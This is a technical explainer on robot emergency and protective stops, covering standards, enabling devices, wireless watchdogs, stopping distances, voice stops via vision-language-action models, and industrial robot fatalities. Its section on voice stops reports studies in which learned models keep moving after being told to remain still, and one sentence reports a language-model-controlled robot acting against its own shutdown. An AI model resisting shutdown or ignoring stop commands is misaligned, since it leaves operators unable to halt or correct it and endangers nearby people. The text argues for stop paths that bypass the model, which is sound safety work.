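The robot standard used to require PL d for all safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 of the 2025 edition gives each function its own default level, from which a designer may depart after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. The emergency stop, though a last resort, has the lower level because it only supplements the protective stop, which has to work every time somebody walks into the cell. IBF Solutions describes the annex with these levels as informative (guidance), but the contents list from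 ISO (2025) marks the annex on performance requirements as normative (binding), so designers should check the standard itself before treating the defaults as optional.

Manufacturers often exceed the default. Universal Robots certifies all its safety functions to PL d. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, by the Korean robot-arm maker Doosan Robotics, lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop (PL e) and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop (PL d). These figures cover only the arm, so an integrator who adds a badly chosen button or relay can still end up with a poor stop function.

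### Keeping the stop path apart from ordinary software

The robot's ordinary software plans movements, runs the customer's program and communicates with other machines. People change it often, sometimes daily. No B10D value exists for a programming mistake. Hauke and colleagues class software faults as *systematic*, meaning that they are present from the start and appear every time the same conditions occur. Running a copy of a faulty program on a second computer doesn't help, because both copies have the same fault.

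Robot makers therefore give the stop signal its own route. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) describes dedicated safety inputs and safety protocols for emergency and protective stops. An older ABB manual lists hardware stops, which act on a two-channel "run chain", separately from stops that arrive as ordinary input signals. The run chain can still open if the program hangs.

A safety controller also contains software, which its makers have to develop and test under stricter rules. These rules become more demanding as the Performance Level rises, and changes to the software need new checks. Safety messages can share a network cable with ordinary data if their protocol detects lost or corrupted messages. Universal Robots arms support one such protocol, PROFIsafe.

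Ordinary software should be able to request a stop but not prevent one. In one of the handbook's circuits, a standard controller reads a second set of switch contacts and can cut the motor power through its own relay. This adds protection without making the main safety module depend on the standard controller.

### The normal stop in the 2025 standard

European machinery law has long required a control for the normal stop, and IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now treats this stop as a safety function. The stop must bring the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping the load. The standard also aims to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

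Such misuse wears out the button. IDEC and Hauke et al. both use a B10D of 100,000 operations for each contact of an emergency stop button, meaning that one contact in ten would have failed dangerously by then. A crew that presses the button after every batch, say 40 times a day on 250 days a year, would reach that number in ten years. The handbook's calculation assumes 12 presses a year. Routine use may also make people less likely to associate the red button with danger.

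The new rules will take time to reach factories. The EU listed the 2025 edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Universal Robots is aiming for certification by January 2027. Arms already in use can keep running under their 2011 certificates.

### Where the buttons go and what they stop

An emergency stop button has to be red on a yellow background. Leuze advises against text on the button and suggests using the emergency stop symbol if a label is necessary. A visitor who doesn't speak the local language should still know which button to press.

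Stop buttons belong wherever someone may see a hazard developing, including every control station, the entrances to the cell and the places where people load parts by hand. Nobody should have to lean over a conveyor or walk past the moving arm to reach one. A button on the body of a mobile robot is useful to a person the robot has pinned if it is on the side they can reach, but anyone else has to chase the robot to press it.

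According to Leuze, the stop must cover the entire machine unless stopping all of it would cause hazards. Two arms that pass a part between them need a common stop, because a moving arm can push the part into a stationary one. A magnetic gripper should keep its power if it is holding a steel plate overhead, and the extraction fan in a paint booth should probably keep running too. ISO 10218-2 has a clause on the *span of control*, meaning the equipment that a stop covers. The span is easy to get wrong where two cells adjoin, and someone who presses the nearest button may then stop the wrong robot and lose several seconds.

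Wiring many buttons in series to one module saves money but weakens fault detection. If one button has a stuck contact, pressing and releasing another can register as a normal operation and clear the disagreement that would have exposed the fault. Hauke and colleagues assign 90% fault detection to the contacts in their three-button series circuit, compared with 99% for the separately monitored switches in some of their other examples.

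### The enabling device for work inside the cell

According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, technicians have to do some setting work inside the safeguarded space. The light curtain at the entrance may not protect them from the live robot, since they have already passed it. On an ABB arm, a safeguard connected to the automatic stop input works only in automatic mode, so it doesn't protect a technician who has switched to manual.

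In manual mode, the technician carries a teach pendant with a *three-position enabling device*, a spring-loaded switch held with the fingers. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing the switch all the way stops the robot. The third position exists because frightened people may clench their hands instead of opening them, which would keep the robot enabled if the switch had only two positions.

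The enabling device allows the robot to move but shouldn't itself start a programmed movement. The technician has to press a second control to start one. ISO 10218-2 sets PL d as the default for the enabling function. It also limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second, which gives the technician some chance to step back. At full speed, the arm might hit them before their fingers reacted.

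Universal Robots reports that the 2025 edition makes the three-position device mandatory for all robots, including collaborative arms, on which it used to be optional. The edition also makes the single point of control a safety-rated function, so nobody can start the robot from elsewhere while the technician has control through the pendant. This gives a second person in the cell only limited protection, because the robot doesn't stop when that person panics. Anyone who enters the cell should therefore carry an enabling device.

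### Wireless stops and watchdogs

A cable is impractical for a robot that drives around a warehouse, so a wireless stop uses a radio link instead. Losing that link has to stop the robot, just as a broken wire does. The handheld unit sends a message many times a second to report that it is working and that nobody has pressed the button. Each valid message restarts a *watchdog*, a timer in the robot's receiver. If no valid message arrives before the timer runs out, the receiver opens its safety outputs and the robot stops.

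Pressing the button sends an explicit stop message, which normally arrives well before the watchdog expires. In the worst case, the link fails just as the operator presses the button, and the watchdog stops the robot instead. The watchdog also stops the robot if the battery goes flat, the handset is crushed or the operator walks out of range. When the link returns, the robot should stay still until someone resets it, since the operator may have walked in front of it.

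*Pairing* ties a handset to a particular robot. The receiver has to reject messages from every other handset, or a working one in the next aisle could keep the watchdog from tripping after the paired one had failed. Operators can also pick up the wrong handset, whose red button stops a different robot, or mistake a switched-off handset for a working emergency stop. A clear display of the link and the paired machine helps prevent both mistakes.

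FORT Robotics (2026), an American maker of such devices, claims that its Wireless E-Stop Pro has a range of 200 metres, SIL 3 certification and a status display on the handset. It also claims a minimal risk of signal drops in warehouses crowded with competing radio signals. SIL 3 means that the device should very rarely fail to pass on a stop, but it does not measure how often the link drops and stops the robot needlessly. The company's announcement gives no timeout, which buyers should ask for because it determines how far the robot can travel after a press. At 200 metres, an operator may not be able to see whether anyone is standing in front of the robot.

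A shorter timeout stops the robot sooner when the link fails but also causes more needless stops. Suppose the handset sends 20 messages a second and one in ten is lost at random (both figures are invented). A timeout of 0.5 seconds expires after about ten losses in a row, which would happen about once every 18 years of continuous operation. With a timeout of 0.25 seconds, five losses in a row would stop the robot, and this would happen about every hour and a half. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when the robot drives behind a steel rack, so even the longer timeout would cause more stops than this calculation suggests.

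Nuisance stops are also a safety problem. A worker who has to restart a robot every hour will look for a way to bypass the watchdog, and the restart itself may bring people close to the machine. Where possible, better radio coverage or more frequent messages are preferable to a longer timeout. Otherwise, the robot can drive more slowly in areas with poor reception, so that it travels less far during the longer timeout.

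### How far the robot travels before it stops

A mobile robot drives at 1.5 metres per second. Its watchdog is set to 0.5 seconds, the controller needs another 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the robot then slows at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the link fails at the moment the operator presses the button. The robot continues at full speed for 0.6 seconds and then brakes:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

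distance = 1.5 × 0.6 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.90 + 0.56 ≈ 1.46 metres

The operator also has to notice the danger and press the button. If this takes one second, the robot covers another 1.5 metres, for a total of 2.96 metres. Changing one value at a time gives the following distances:

| Change | After the press | With one second of reaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 m | 2.96 m |
| Watchdog halved to 0.25 s | 1.09 m | 2.59 m |
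| Deceleration doubled to 4 m/s² | 1.18 m | 2.68 m |
| Speed halved to 0.75 m/s | 0.59 m | 1.34 m |

Halving the timeout saves about 38 centimetres, which is a quarter of the distance travelled after the press but only an eighth of the total. Halving the speed cuts both distances by more than half, because the robot travels less far during the delay and while braking. Harder braking may tip a tall load. If the stop message gets through at once, the robot stops in about 0.7 metres without relying on the watchdog, so a test in good reception will understate the worst-case stopping distance.

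Deceleration should be measured with the heaviest load and on the worst floor the robot will meet. CEN's edition of ISO 10218-1 has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance, but the standard doesn't cover mobility hazards, so the integrator has to test the driving base separately.

Safeguards need a distance calculation of their own, for which designers use ISO 13855. The principle, as Industrial Technology's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* puts it, is that dangerous movement must end before any part of the body reaches the danger point. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

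S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the overall response time, from detection until the dangerous movement has ended. DDS allows for a person reaching past the safeguard before it detects them. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, it replaces the older allowance C and covers reaching over, through and under the protective field. Z is for further supplements that depend on the installation.

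Human reaction time doesn't appear in the formula because a safeguard works without anyone having to notice the danger. If a scanner on the same mobile robot triggers the stop directly, the robot needs 0.1 seconds to respond and 0.75 seconds to brake, ignoring the scanner's own delay. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.36 metres, and the robot covers 0.71 metres. The scanner therefore has to detect the person at least 2.07 metres away, plus DDS and Z.

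Earlier editions of ISO 13855 dealt mainly with people approaching fixed machines. The 2024 edition has separate clauses for the approach speeds of the human body and of mobile machinery (ISO, 2024). It also includes a dynamic separation distance for mobile applications in which the direction of a person's approach is unknown (BSI, *BS EN ISO 13855*, 2024). A fixed warning zone must be sized for the worst combination of speeds, while a robot that recalculates the distance as it moves can drive closer to people when it is going slowly.

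## Stopping a robot by voice or through its AI model

A person whose hands are full, or who is across the room from the nearest button, may find it easiest to shout "stop", and this seems natural with a robot that already responds to sentences such as "put the bowl on the plate". Many such robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a learned model that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot movements. A shouted "stop" passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the motors. That software is usually much less reliable than the hardware stop path, and the model at the end of the chain may not have learned to hold still.

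### From the spoken word to the motors

Stopping a robot by voice starts with speech recognition. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), a paper about a robot arm that assembles a wooden puzzle, describes a typical setup.

The software ignores quiet sounds, cuts the rest into one-second pieces and sends each piece to Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. It compares the resulting text with a short list of commands. It accepts a match only if the confidence score is above 0.9 and the spelling differs by at most two characters. The reported accuracy is 94%.

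A spoken stop command can be lost or delayed at each of these points. A word spoken at the start of a one-second piece of audio isn't processed until the piece ends, and a word split across two pieces may not be recognised in either. If the recogniser runs on a distant server, a network fault stops all spoken commands from reaching the robot. The confidence threshold is also better suited to starting than to stopping, because a robot should wait when "start" is recognised with low confidence but should still act on a low-confidence "stop".

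If the recognised text then goes to the VLA as a new instruction, it has no effect until the software next queries the model. VLAs usually produce a *chunk* of several actions at once, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next query. In *DERAIL* (2026), a paper on changing a robot's instruction in the middle of a task, the open models OpenVLA-OFT and Fast-WAM execute eight and ten actions per query, respectively. At the 20 steps per second of the paper's recordings, those queued actions last 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The software can discard the queue when a new instruction arrives, but only if somebody has programmed it to. The model then has to compute a new chunk that keeps the arm still.

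Measured delays between a spoken command and the robot's response vary widely across systems. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* (Benayed and Masmoudi, 2026) reports 0.8 seconds from voice to motion. The medical robot in *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems* took about 2.5 seconds to respond to a spoken command for continuous linear movement, compared with 0.5 seconds for a manual command. A mobile robot driving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 1.2 metres before it began to brake with a 0.8-second delay, and 3.75 metres with a 2.5-second delay.

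### Recognising "stop" in noise

Short, distinctive commands do well in the published tests, though most of these tests are small. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a non-native English speaker gave each command ten times in quiet and ten times in noise like that of a busy restaurant. The recogniser recognised "stop robot" every time in both conditions, but "open tool" only seven times out of ten in the noise. The medical robot also recognised every "stop". Ten out of ten is weak evidence for a safety function, because a recogniser that missed a quarter of all stops would still get ten in a row right about one time in 18.

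A detector for a single word seems to work better than a system that must interpret a full sentence. *Marvin* (2021), a paper on a household robot, reports that with other people talking, the robot detected its trigger word 95% of the time but understood only 84% of the commands that followed. Detecting the trigger word took less than half a second, while feedback on a full command took 1.45 seconds. The trigger was a wake word rather than "stop", but the same technique could detect either.

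How well a robot recognises spoken commands also depends on where the person stands. *An intent-based approach for creating assistive robots' control systems* (2020) tested keyword detection from 12 places in a home while the robot stood still, and accuracy fell sharply in some of them, such as a kitchen area behind closets. When the robot moved, a rigidly mounted microphone picked up so much rumble that recognising speech became almost impossible. That is a serious problem for a spoken stop, because people mostly need one while the robot is moving.

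*WeHelp* (2024) tested a helper robot for wheelchair users with four people and found that speech recognition worked well despite background noise but depended strongly on the speaker's accent. An average over several users can therefore hide one person whose speech the robot rarely recognizes.

Recognising speech is even harder in factories, where background noise is very likely to interfere, according to *Coordinating Shared Tasks in Human-Robot Collaboration by Commands*. At a weld inspection workstation, *Assessing the Value of Multimodal Interfaces* found a recognition rate of only 82% among 13 people, with a server humming at 44 dB, far quieter than most factory halls. The workstation also rejected voices from more than 30 degrees off axis. This keeps a colleague's conversation from starting the machine, but it would also block a colleague's warning shout. Benayed and Masmoudi, however,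 report reliable operation at 70 to 75 dB after training their recogniser for the wheelchair's small vocabulary, although their main error rate, 6.7% of words, is for quiet rooms.

Gestures avoid the noise problem. *Industrial Robot Control by Means of Gestures and Voice Commands* reports no unrecognised gesture commands in its tests of a robot arm with a depth camera, and notes that the operator can switch the robot off without a control panel. But the camera has to see the gesture, so this method doesn't work for someone whose arms are trapped or who is standing behind the robot.

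A robot stops if the wire to its stop button is cut, but not if its microphone fails, because a dead microphone sounds the same as an operator who isn't speaking. A designer could partly fix this by having the robot play a test tone at intervals and stop if the microphone doesn't pick it up. This would detect a broken microphone, but not a speech recogniser that works poorly for a particular accent.

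### Why a VLA has little reason to hold still

If the recogniser gets the word right and the VLA receives "stop" as its instruction, whether the arm stops depends on what the model learned. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* why it may have learned very little about stopping. Engineers train these models to imitate demonstrations that each begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete. Some also delete moments when the robot stands still, since these add nothing to the task. The training data then contain no example in which the right response is to stay still, and the model produces a chunk of movement for every input.

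The camera image can also outweigh the instruction. In demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, so that sight becomes a strong cue to continue. *DERAIL* replaced every instruction in LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks, with "remain still". The five models tested still completed the original task between 19% and 60% of the time on average. When *DERAIL* kept the original instructions and replaced the camera images with a plain colour, no model averaged more than 1.9%.

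This is partly because the scene often makes the robot's task obvious in three of the four task groups. In the fourth, where ten tasks share one kitchen, the completion rate for the original task fell to between 1.6% and 12.8%. But a robot that fails at the original task may be doing another task rather than standing still.

Tests on one task isolated the cue that OpenVLA-OFT was following. When the instruction changed to "remain still" while the robot was partway to a bowl, the model still lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It did so in 17 of 20 trials when the researchers masked everything in the camera images except the robot and the bowl. When they hid the robot in one camera view and froze the other, it never lifted the bowl, although the arm kept moving.

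*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in real robots. When the instruction was changed to name a different object within reach, two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, still went for the original object in 81% and 94% of real-world trials. The new target could be read out from the models' internal signals, so the models had registered the change but did not act on it. These trials tested changes of target rather than stop commands, but a stop instruction also has to pass through the model to control the arm.

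### Moving without an instruction

A garbled or dropped "stop" may reach the model as nonsense or as empty text. Jang and colleagues tested such inputs on six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families. Each checkpoint controlled a robot in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, starting from the same 200 arrangements of objects. They counted the robot as not having started only if its arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

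Each of the six checkpoints ran 200 episodes with an empty instruction, and the robot moved in every episode. Five checkpoints completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, did so in only 2.5%, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes. The instructions "Do something" and "xxx" set the robots moving just as reliably.

The instruction did affect the two GR00T checkpoints that the researchers tested further, but only by changing which task the robot did. Given a different feasible task, they completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes. Given an impossible one, such as "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

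Jang and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **A written rule.** They put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It stopped none of the six checkpoints and increased unrequested completions in three. SmolVLA's success on genuine tasks fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. They tried only this one wording.
- **A gate.** Before the first movement, software asks the model for two chunks, one for the actual instruction and one for an empty text. If the two are nearly the same, the instruction has made no difference, and the software holds the arm. This worked for five checkpoints, which stayed put in 96% to 100% of episodes without a real task and wrongly refused at most 5% of genuine instructions. For π0.5 it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of genuine instructions.
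- **Further training.** They trained one model on data in which 15% of the instructions were replaced by empty, vague or random text, with holding still as the correct response. Over 1,800 episodes with such inputs, the three resulting versions never completed a task. Only one of them kept the arm reliably in place, while the other two often drifted. All three still moved when an instruction named an object that wasn't there.

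The gate is the most useful of these, but it runs only once, before the robot starts, so it cannot act on a stop command given later. Repeating the comparison during the task may not help much. *DERAIL* shows cases in which a gripper close to an object receives almost the same actions whatever the instruction.

### Switching to "remain still" in the middle of a task

A model may fail to obey a stop command because it never saw one in training, so *DERAIL* also tests OpenVLA-OFT after training it on such a command. The researchers gave it 100 extra training examples, each 20 steps long, that paired "remain still" with zero arm movement, along with 50 ordinary demonstrations. They then ran each of ten tasks five times, switching the instruction to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, for a total of 50 runs. They discarded the queued actions at the switch, so any further movement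 came from the model's response to the new instruction.

The gripper travelled an average of 7.85 centimetres in the first 20 steps, or about one second, and 41.29 centimetres in 100 steps. After 100 steps it was on average 23.20 centimetres from its position at the moment of the switch, and more than 10 centimetres away in every run, so trembling on the spot cannot account for the movement.

This result comes from one model with modest extra training, and all the holding examples had the gripper open. A model trained on many more stops, including stops with an object in the gripper, might do better, and the next study gives some reason to think so.

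### Prohibited tasks and dropped bottles

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to make a model permanently stop performing a particular task. Their experiments use no stop command. Instead, the researchers alter the model beforehand so that it should no longer carry out the task, even when the instruction names it. The results therefore concern prohibited tasks, but they also show what a model does when it should stop partway through a task.

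In simulation, the original OpenVLA-OFT began each task and an altered version took over, either shortly after the gripper had closed or about halfway from there to completion. One altered version had learned to return the arm to its home position instead of doing the task. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the robot from the beginning, but it did every time it took over midway. With a bottle already in the gripper, it didn't finish the prohibited placement, but 65% of midway takeovers ended in a physical incident such as a dropped bottle. A test that only checked whether the task was completed would have recorded these incidents as successes.

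Liu, Wang and colleagues' method trains the model to hold its position and leave the gripper unchanged, using examples from every stage of the prohibited task. Averaged over three groups of tasks, completion of the prohibited task after takeover fell from 99.7% with the unaltered model to 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. With six other methods, it was between 11.6% and 50.6%. The altered models still succeeded at 93% to 97% of the permitted tasks.

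The model completed 99% to 100% of the tasks after takeover when the examples of holding still came only from before the gripper closed, but only 0.6% when the same number of examples was spread over the whole task. This difference may partly explain the failure in *DERAIL*, where the model had learned to hold still only with an open gripper.

Holding did not always work. With a bowl between a plate and a small dish, the model still completed 27.5% of the tasks after a midway takeover. The researchers had also chosen tasks for which holding was a suitable response, which they checked with a fixed command that requested no arm movement and left the gripper alone. This command kept the held object within 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres of its position on average, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 centimetres for the trained model. If the software has already determined that the robot should hold, sending this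 command directly is simpler and more accurate than using the model.

All three stopping studies took place in simulation. Jang and colleagues used a single kitchen layout, and the other two tested stopping only with OpenVLA-OFT. The studies used models that anyone can download, so a commercial robot with its own safety software may behave quite differently. The percentages are poor predictions for any particular product, but they are a reason not to assume that a robot will stop because its instruction has changed.

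### A stop detector outside the model

In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of a model on a real humanoid robot. One copy controlled the current task while the other monitored incoming speech. They trained the model to produce a special halt marker when it received a spoken stop request. Ordinary software then interrupted the first copy's actions and sent the robot a halt command. The robot stopped in all 30 trials. Before this training, the underlying model never gave the right response to a stop request.

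This shows that a learned model can recognise a stop request, provided that something else carries it out. Thirty successful trials are too few to show that the arrangement is dependable enough for emergencies, since a system that failed one time in ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time. Spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, and a stop with a similar delay would come too late to prevent many accidents. In tests of a change of task instead of a stop, the robot occasionally answered in words but carried on with the old task, and an operator who hears such a reply may well assume that the robot has obeyed.

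A spoken stop can be a convenience, but it needs its own detector and a way to stop the robot that doesn't pass through the vision-language-action (VLA) model. The detector should run on the robot, listen all the time without a wake word, and recognise several likely words, because a frightened person may shout "no" or "wait". When it hears one, separate software should block the model's output, discard the queued actions and command the robot to hold. A spoken stop doesn't replace the emergency stop button, which still has to work when the detector misses the word.

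The command that ends a stop needs the same care. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a robot arm handles "stop" separately from ordinary commands, which it forwards to the planner only when they end in "execute". The arm detected the stop word in every trial with three participants. But the stop ends when the user says "okay", which people also say to reassure each other after a fright, so a reset button would be safer.

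Keeping the stop function independent of the model also matters because researchers have reported that a language model controlling a robot sometimes acted against its own shutdown. Critics, however, attribute similar results in software tests to ambiguous instructions.

An external stop can itself do harm. Cutting the power can make the gripper drop its load, and if a robot freezes in position while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps running. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unstable object, or contact that has already begun, may call for controlled movement such as putting the object down or withdrawing.

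This is an argument for choosing the safe state in advance rather than leaving the stop to the VLA. A simple controller can tilt the kettle upright and then hold it there, if its designer has foreseen the pour. That will usually be the best response to a spoken stop, which often means only "wait a moment". The red button still has to work without that controller, even if some water spills.

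## How stop commands are missed and people are hurt

A stop protects someone only if a person or sensor detects the danger, the right control is within reach, the signal reaches the robot, and the robot stops in time and stays stopped. Accident investigators often can't tell which step failed, because their reports tend to leave out whether anyone tried to stop the robot. Published counts give better information about what the victims were doing.

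### When robot accidents happen

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal injuries at work. In 32 of them (78%), the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths (58.5%) mention maintenance, and 17 of those specify the job. In 12 of those 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

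Maintenance is recorded in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Some of the earlier deaths probably happened during maintenance that nobody wrote down, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that maintenance became more dangerous. The census gave investigators much more space for their descriptions from 2011, and the share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from about half to nine in ten.

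Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 robot injuries from the early 1980s or before. Fifteen happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 during normal operation, although robots spend far more time in normal operation. If, for illustration, repair, programming and set-up had taken 5% of the robots' running time, the hourly injury rate during that work would have been about 20 times the rate during normal operation.

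The largest collection is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 insurance claims. Most of the injuries were minor, and 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Stopping the robot would have made no difference to many of them, since a fifth were strains from lifting and similar effort. Each claim describes what happened in only one to three sentences, so the researchers could not tell in 33% of cases whether the robot had power, or in 55% whether it stood in a cage. Annual claims fell by about half over the period. The researchers tentatively link this to better safety standards, but they did not compare the claims with the number of robots in use.

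Neither study has a category for attempts to stop the robot. The keyword "robot" also doesn't reliably identify accidents that robots caused. *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes a death from natural causes under that keyword. Suresh and colleagues had to discard more than half of the 2,399 claims their own keyword search found.

### Nobody sees the danger

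The operator who died in the die-casting accident of July 1984 was alone with the robot, and the man at the next machine could not see him, according to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. The man heard an air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look and found the operator pinned against the safety pole.

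Etherton and Collins (1990), in *Working with robots*, estimate that the operator was trapped for about 30 minutes. If the hissing began when the robot caught him, roughly half that time passed before anyone knew he was trapped. Robert Williams also lay undiscovered, for half an hour.

A safety assessor can spot this problem by checking whether the inside of the cell is visible from each neighbouring workstation. Sanderson and colleagues recommend laying out workstations so that co-workers can recognise an emergency, but that helps only while a co-worker is there and happens to look. A scanner or pressure mat that detects a person anywhere in the cell works without a witness. It would also have covered the space behind the 1984 robot, where neither the victim nor the management had recognised a hazard.

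Robots that work outside a cell need other measures. Safety researchers who investigated injuries involving newer types of robots in Washington State suggested a spotter to assist the operator and a radio-based proximity warning, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. A warning is weaker than a sensor that stops the machine automatically, because someone still has to press the stop.

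### Nobody can reach or find the control

On 11 October 1986, a robot in an American car-parts factory hit a 51-year-old operator in the chest during a normal programmed movement. It knocked him back onto a conveyor and kept pressing down on him. Co-workers found him near death, entered through the gate and used a teach pendant to raise the arm. He died because the compression of his chest had stopped him breathing.

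Etherton and Collins report that the factory afterwards installed a taut cord inside the workstation that triggers an emergency stop when pushed or pulled. It also added an emergency stop button to the pendant and taught people who worked near the robot, but not on it, how it operated. These changes suggest that stopping the robot from inside the cell had been difficult. But the investigators do not report that the victim reached for a control and missed it, or that his colleagues looked for one.

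A cord suits a trapped person better than a button. Someone lying across a conveyor with one free arm can reach a cord that runs its whole length, but can reach a button only if it is on the same side as that arm. The designer can check whether a stop is within reach by locking out the robot and asking a volunteer to lie where the robot's arm might pin them and reach for the nearest one.

The rescuers in 1984 could not make their first control pendant work, and NIOSH does not explain whether it was faulty or they were using it incorrectly. NIOSH does not mention an emergency stop either. There may have been none within reach, or somebody may have pressed one without relieving the pressure on the man's chest. At Akashi, by contrast, colleagues reportedly did not know that opening the fence would cut the power.

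New workers are especially likely to have this problem. Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, 98 of them from people working in factories. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and get too little safety training. If a worker can't point to the nearest stop button on their first day, the factory needs a more visible button as well as a better induction.

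Reaching for a control can itself cause an injury. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. It is unclear from the claim whether he wanted to stop the vehicle or restart it. Either way, the switch should have been on the outside of the vehicle, away from the wheels.

### The control stops a different machine

Investigators did not find that anyone had pressed the wrong robot's stop button in any of these accidents. The mistake could easily go unrecorded, though, because the robot that was stopped shows no damage and the person who pressed the button may not realise what happened.

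The 1984 rescue suggests how someone could grab the wrong pendant. The pendant that finally freed the operator came from another robot, so the factory had at least two that could do the same job. If two such pendants lie on a bench between adjoining cells, a frightened person will probably grab the nearer one. A holder fixed to each cell and a cable too short to reach the neighbouring cell both make a mix-up less likely.

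The simplest solution for fixed buttons near the boundary between two cells is to make each button stop both. Some production is lost when only one robot is at fault, but nobody has to work out which button stops which machine. If separate stops are necessary, pressing each button in turn during commissioning will at least show whether an unprepared observer can predict which robot will halt.

### The signal is never sent

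Both American victims of the 1980s worked in cells with an interlocked gate, which stops the robot when someone opens it. Both men apparently entered without opening the gate, so it never sent a stop signal.

NIOSH measured two gaps through which a person could bypass the 1984 gate. The gap between the gate and the die-casting machine was 32 inches (81 centimetres) wide, about the width of an ordinary door. The second gap, at the other end of the railing, was 19 inches (48 centimetres) wide, and the railing itself was only waist-high. In the 1986 cell, only half of the folding gate had an interlock, and two other openings were unguarded. The investigators could not establish why either man entered, although the 1984 victim was probably cleaning scrap metal off the floor with his air hose.

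Both factories had earlier warnings. Colleagues had seen the die-casting operator inside the cell while the robot was running and told him not to do it. The 1986 victim had been hit on the back of the head and knocked down by the same robot ten months earlier. He crawled out and went to the first-aid room. The factory then added the folding gate and told him again to stop the robot before going in, but it did not close the openings.

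NIOSH concluded that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor in the 1984 death. He had ignored his training, but the gap let him enter the cell every day without stopping the robot, and the company closed it with a chain-link fence soon after he died. A supervisor who sees someone inside a running cell should therefore find out how the person got in, as well as reprimand them.

Sanderson and colleagues describe him as one of the most adept operators in the plant, while Etherton and Collins call him newly trained. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) explains the difference: he had spent 15 years in die-casting but had completed his robot course only three weeks before the accident. The 1986 victim had worked with his robot system for nine years. Both men were able to walk into the robot's cell, and neither recent training nor long practice kept them out.

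Sanderson and colleagues also wonder whether bored operators create work for themselves, and whether some come to see the robot as a teammate. The 1984 victim had nicknamed his robot "Robby", but this is weak evidence, because many people name their cars and are still careful around traffic.

The time lost to stopping is a more practical explanation for many bypassed interlocks. In an invented example, a jam takes 20 seconds to clear, but stopping and restarting the line adds five minutes. With ten jams in a shift, the correct procedure takes 53 minutes, while the dangerous shortcut of clearing them without stopping the line takes a little over three. A crew under pressure to meet a target will be tempted to reach past the gate despite their training.

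Worry about lost production may also make people hesitate to press the emergency stop itself. Neither Sanderson and colleagues nor the other investigators of these deaths give evidence on this. The main support is a remark by Kawaguchi and colleagues that people are more reluctant to press the button on larger lines. The evidence on whether people choose the wrong control under stress is no better. The 1984 rescuers kept trying a pendant that wasn't working, but we can't call that a mistake without knowing what other controls they had.

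Designers can reduce the temptation to bypass the gate without waiting for better studies. They can divide a long line into sections that stop separately, and they can make the robot enter a monitored standstill when someone requests access at the gate, so that it can restart quickly afterward. A maintenance log that records dozens of jams but hardly any gate openings is a strong sign that people are getting in some other way.

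### The robot receives the signal and keeps moving

Accidents caused by a missed stop command are hard to prove, because investigators would need a record of both the command and the robot's response. The experiments with vision-language-action models show that a learned model can keep moving after being told to hold still, but those were simulations, so nobody could get hurt.

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, contains allegations about emergency stops. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

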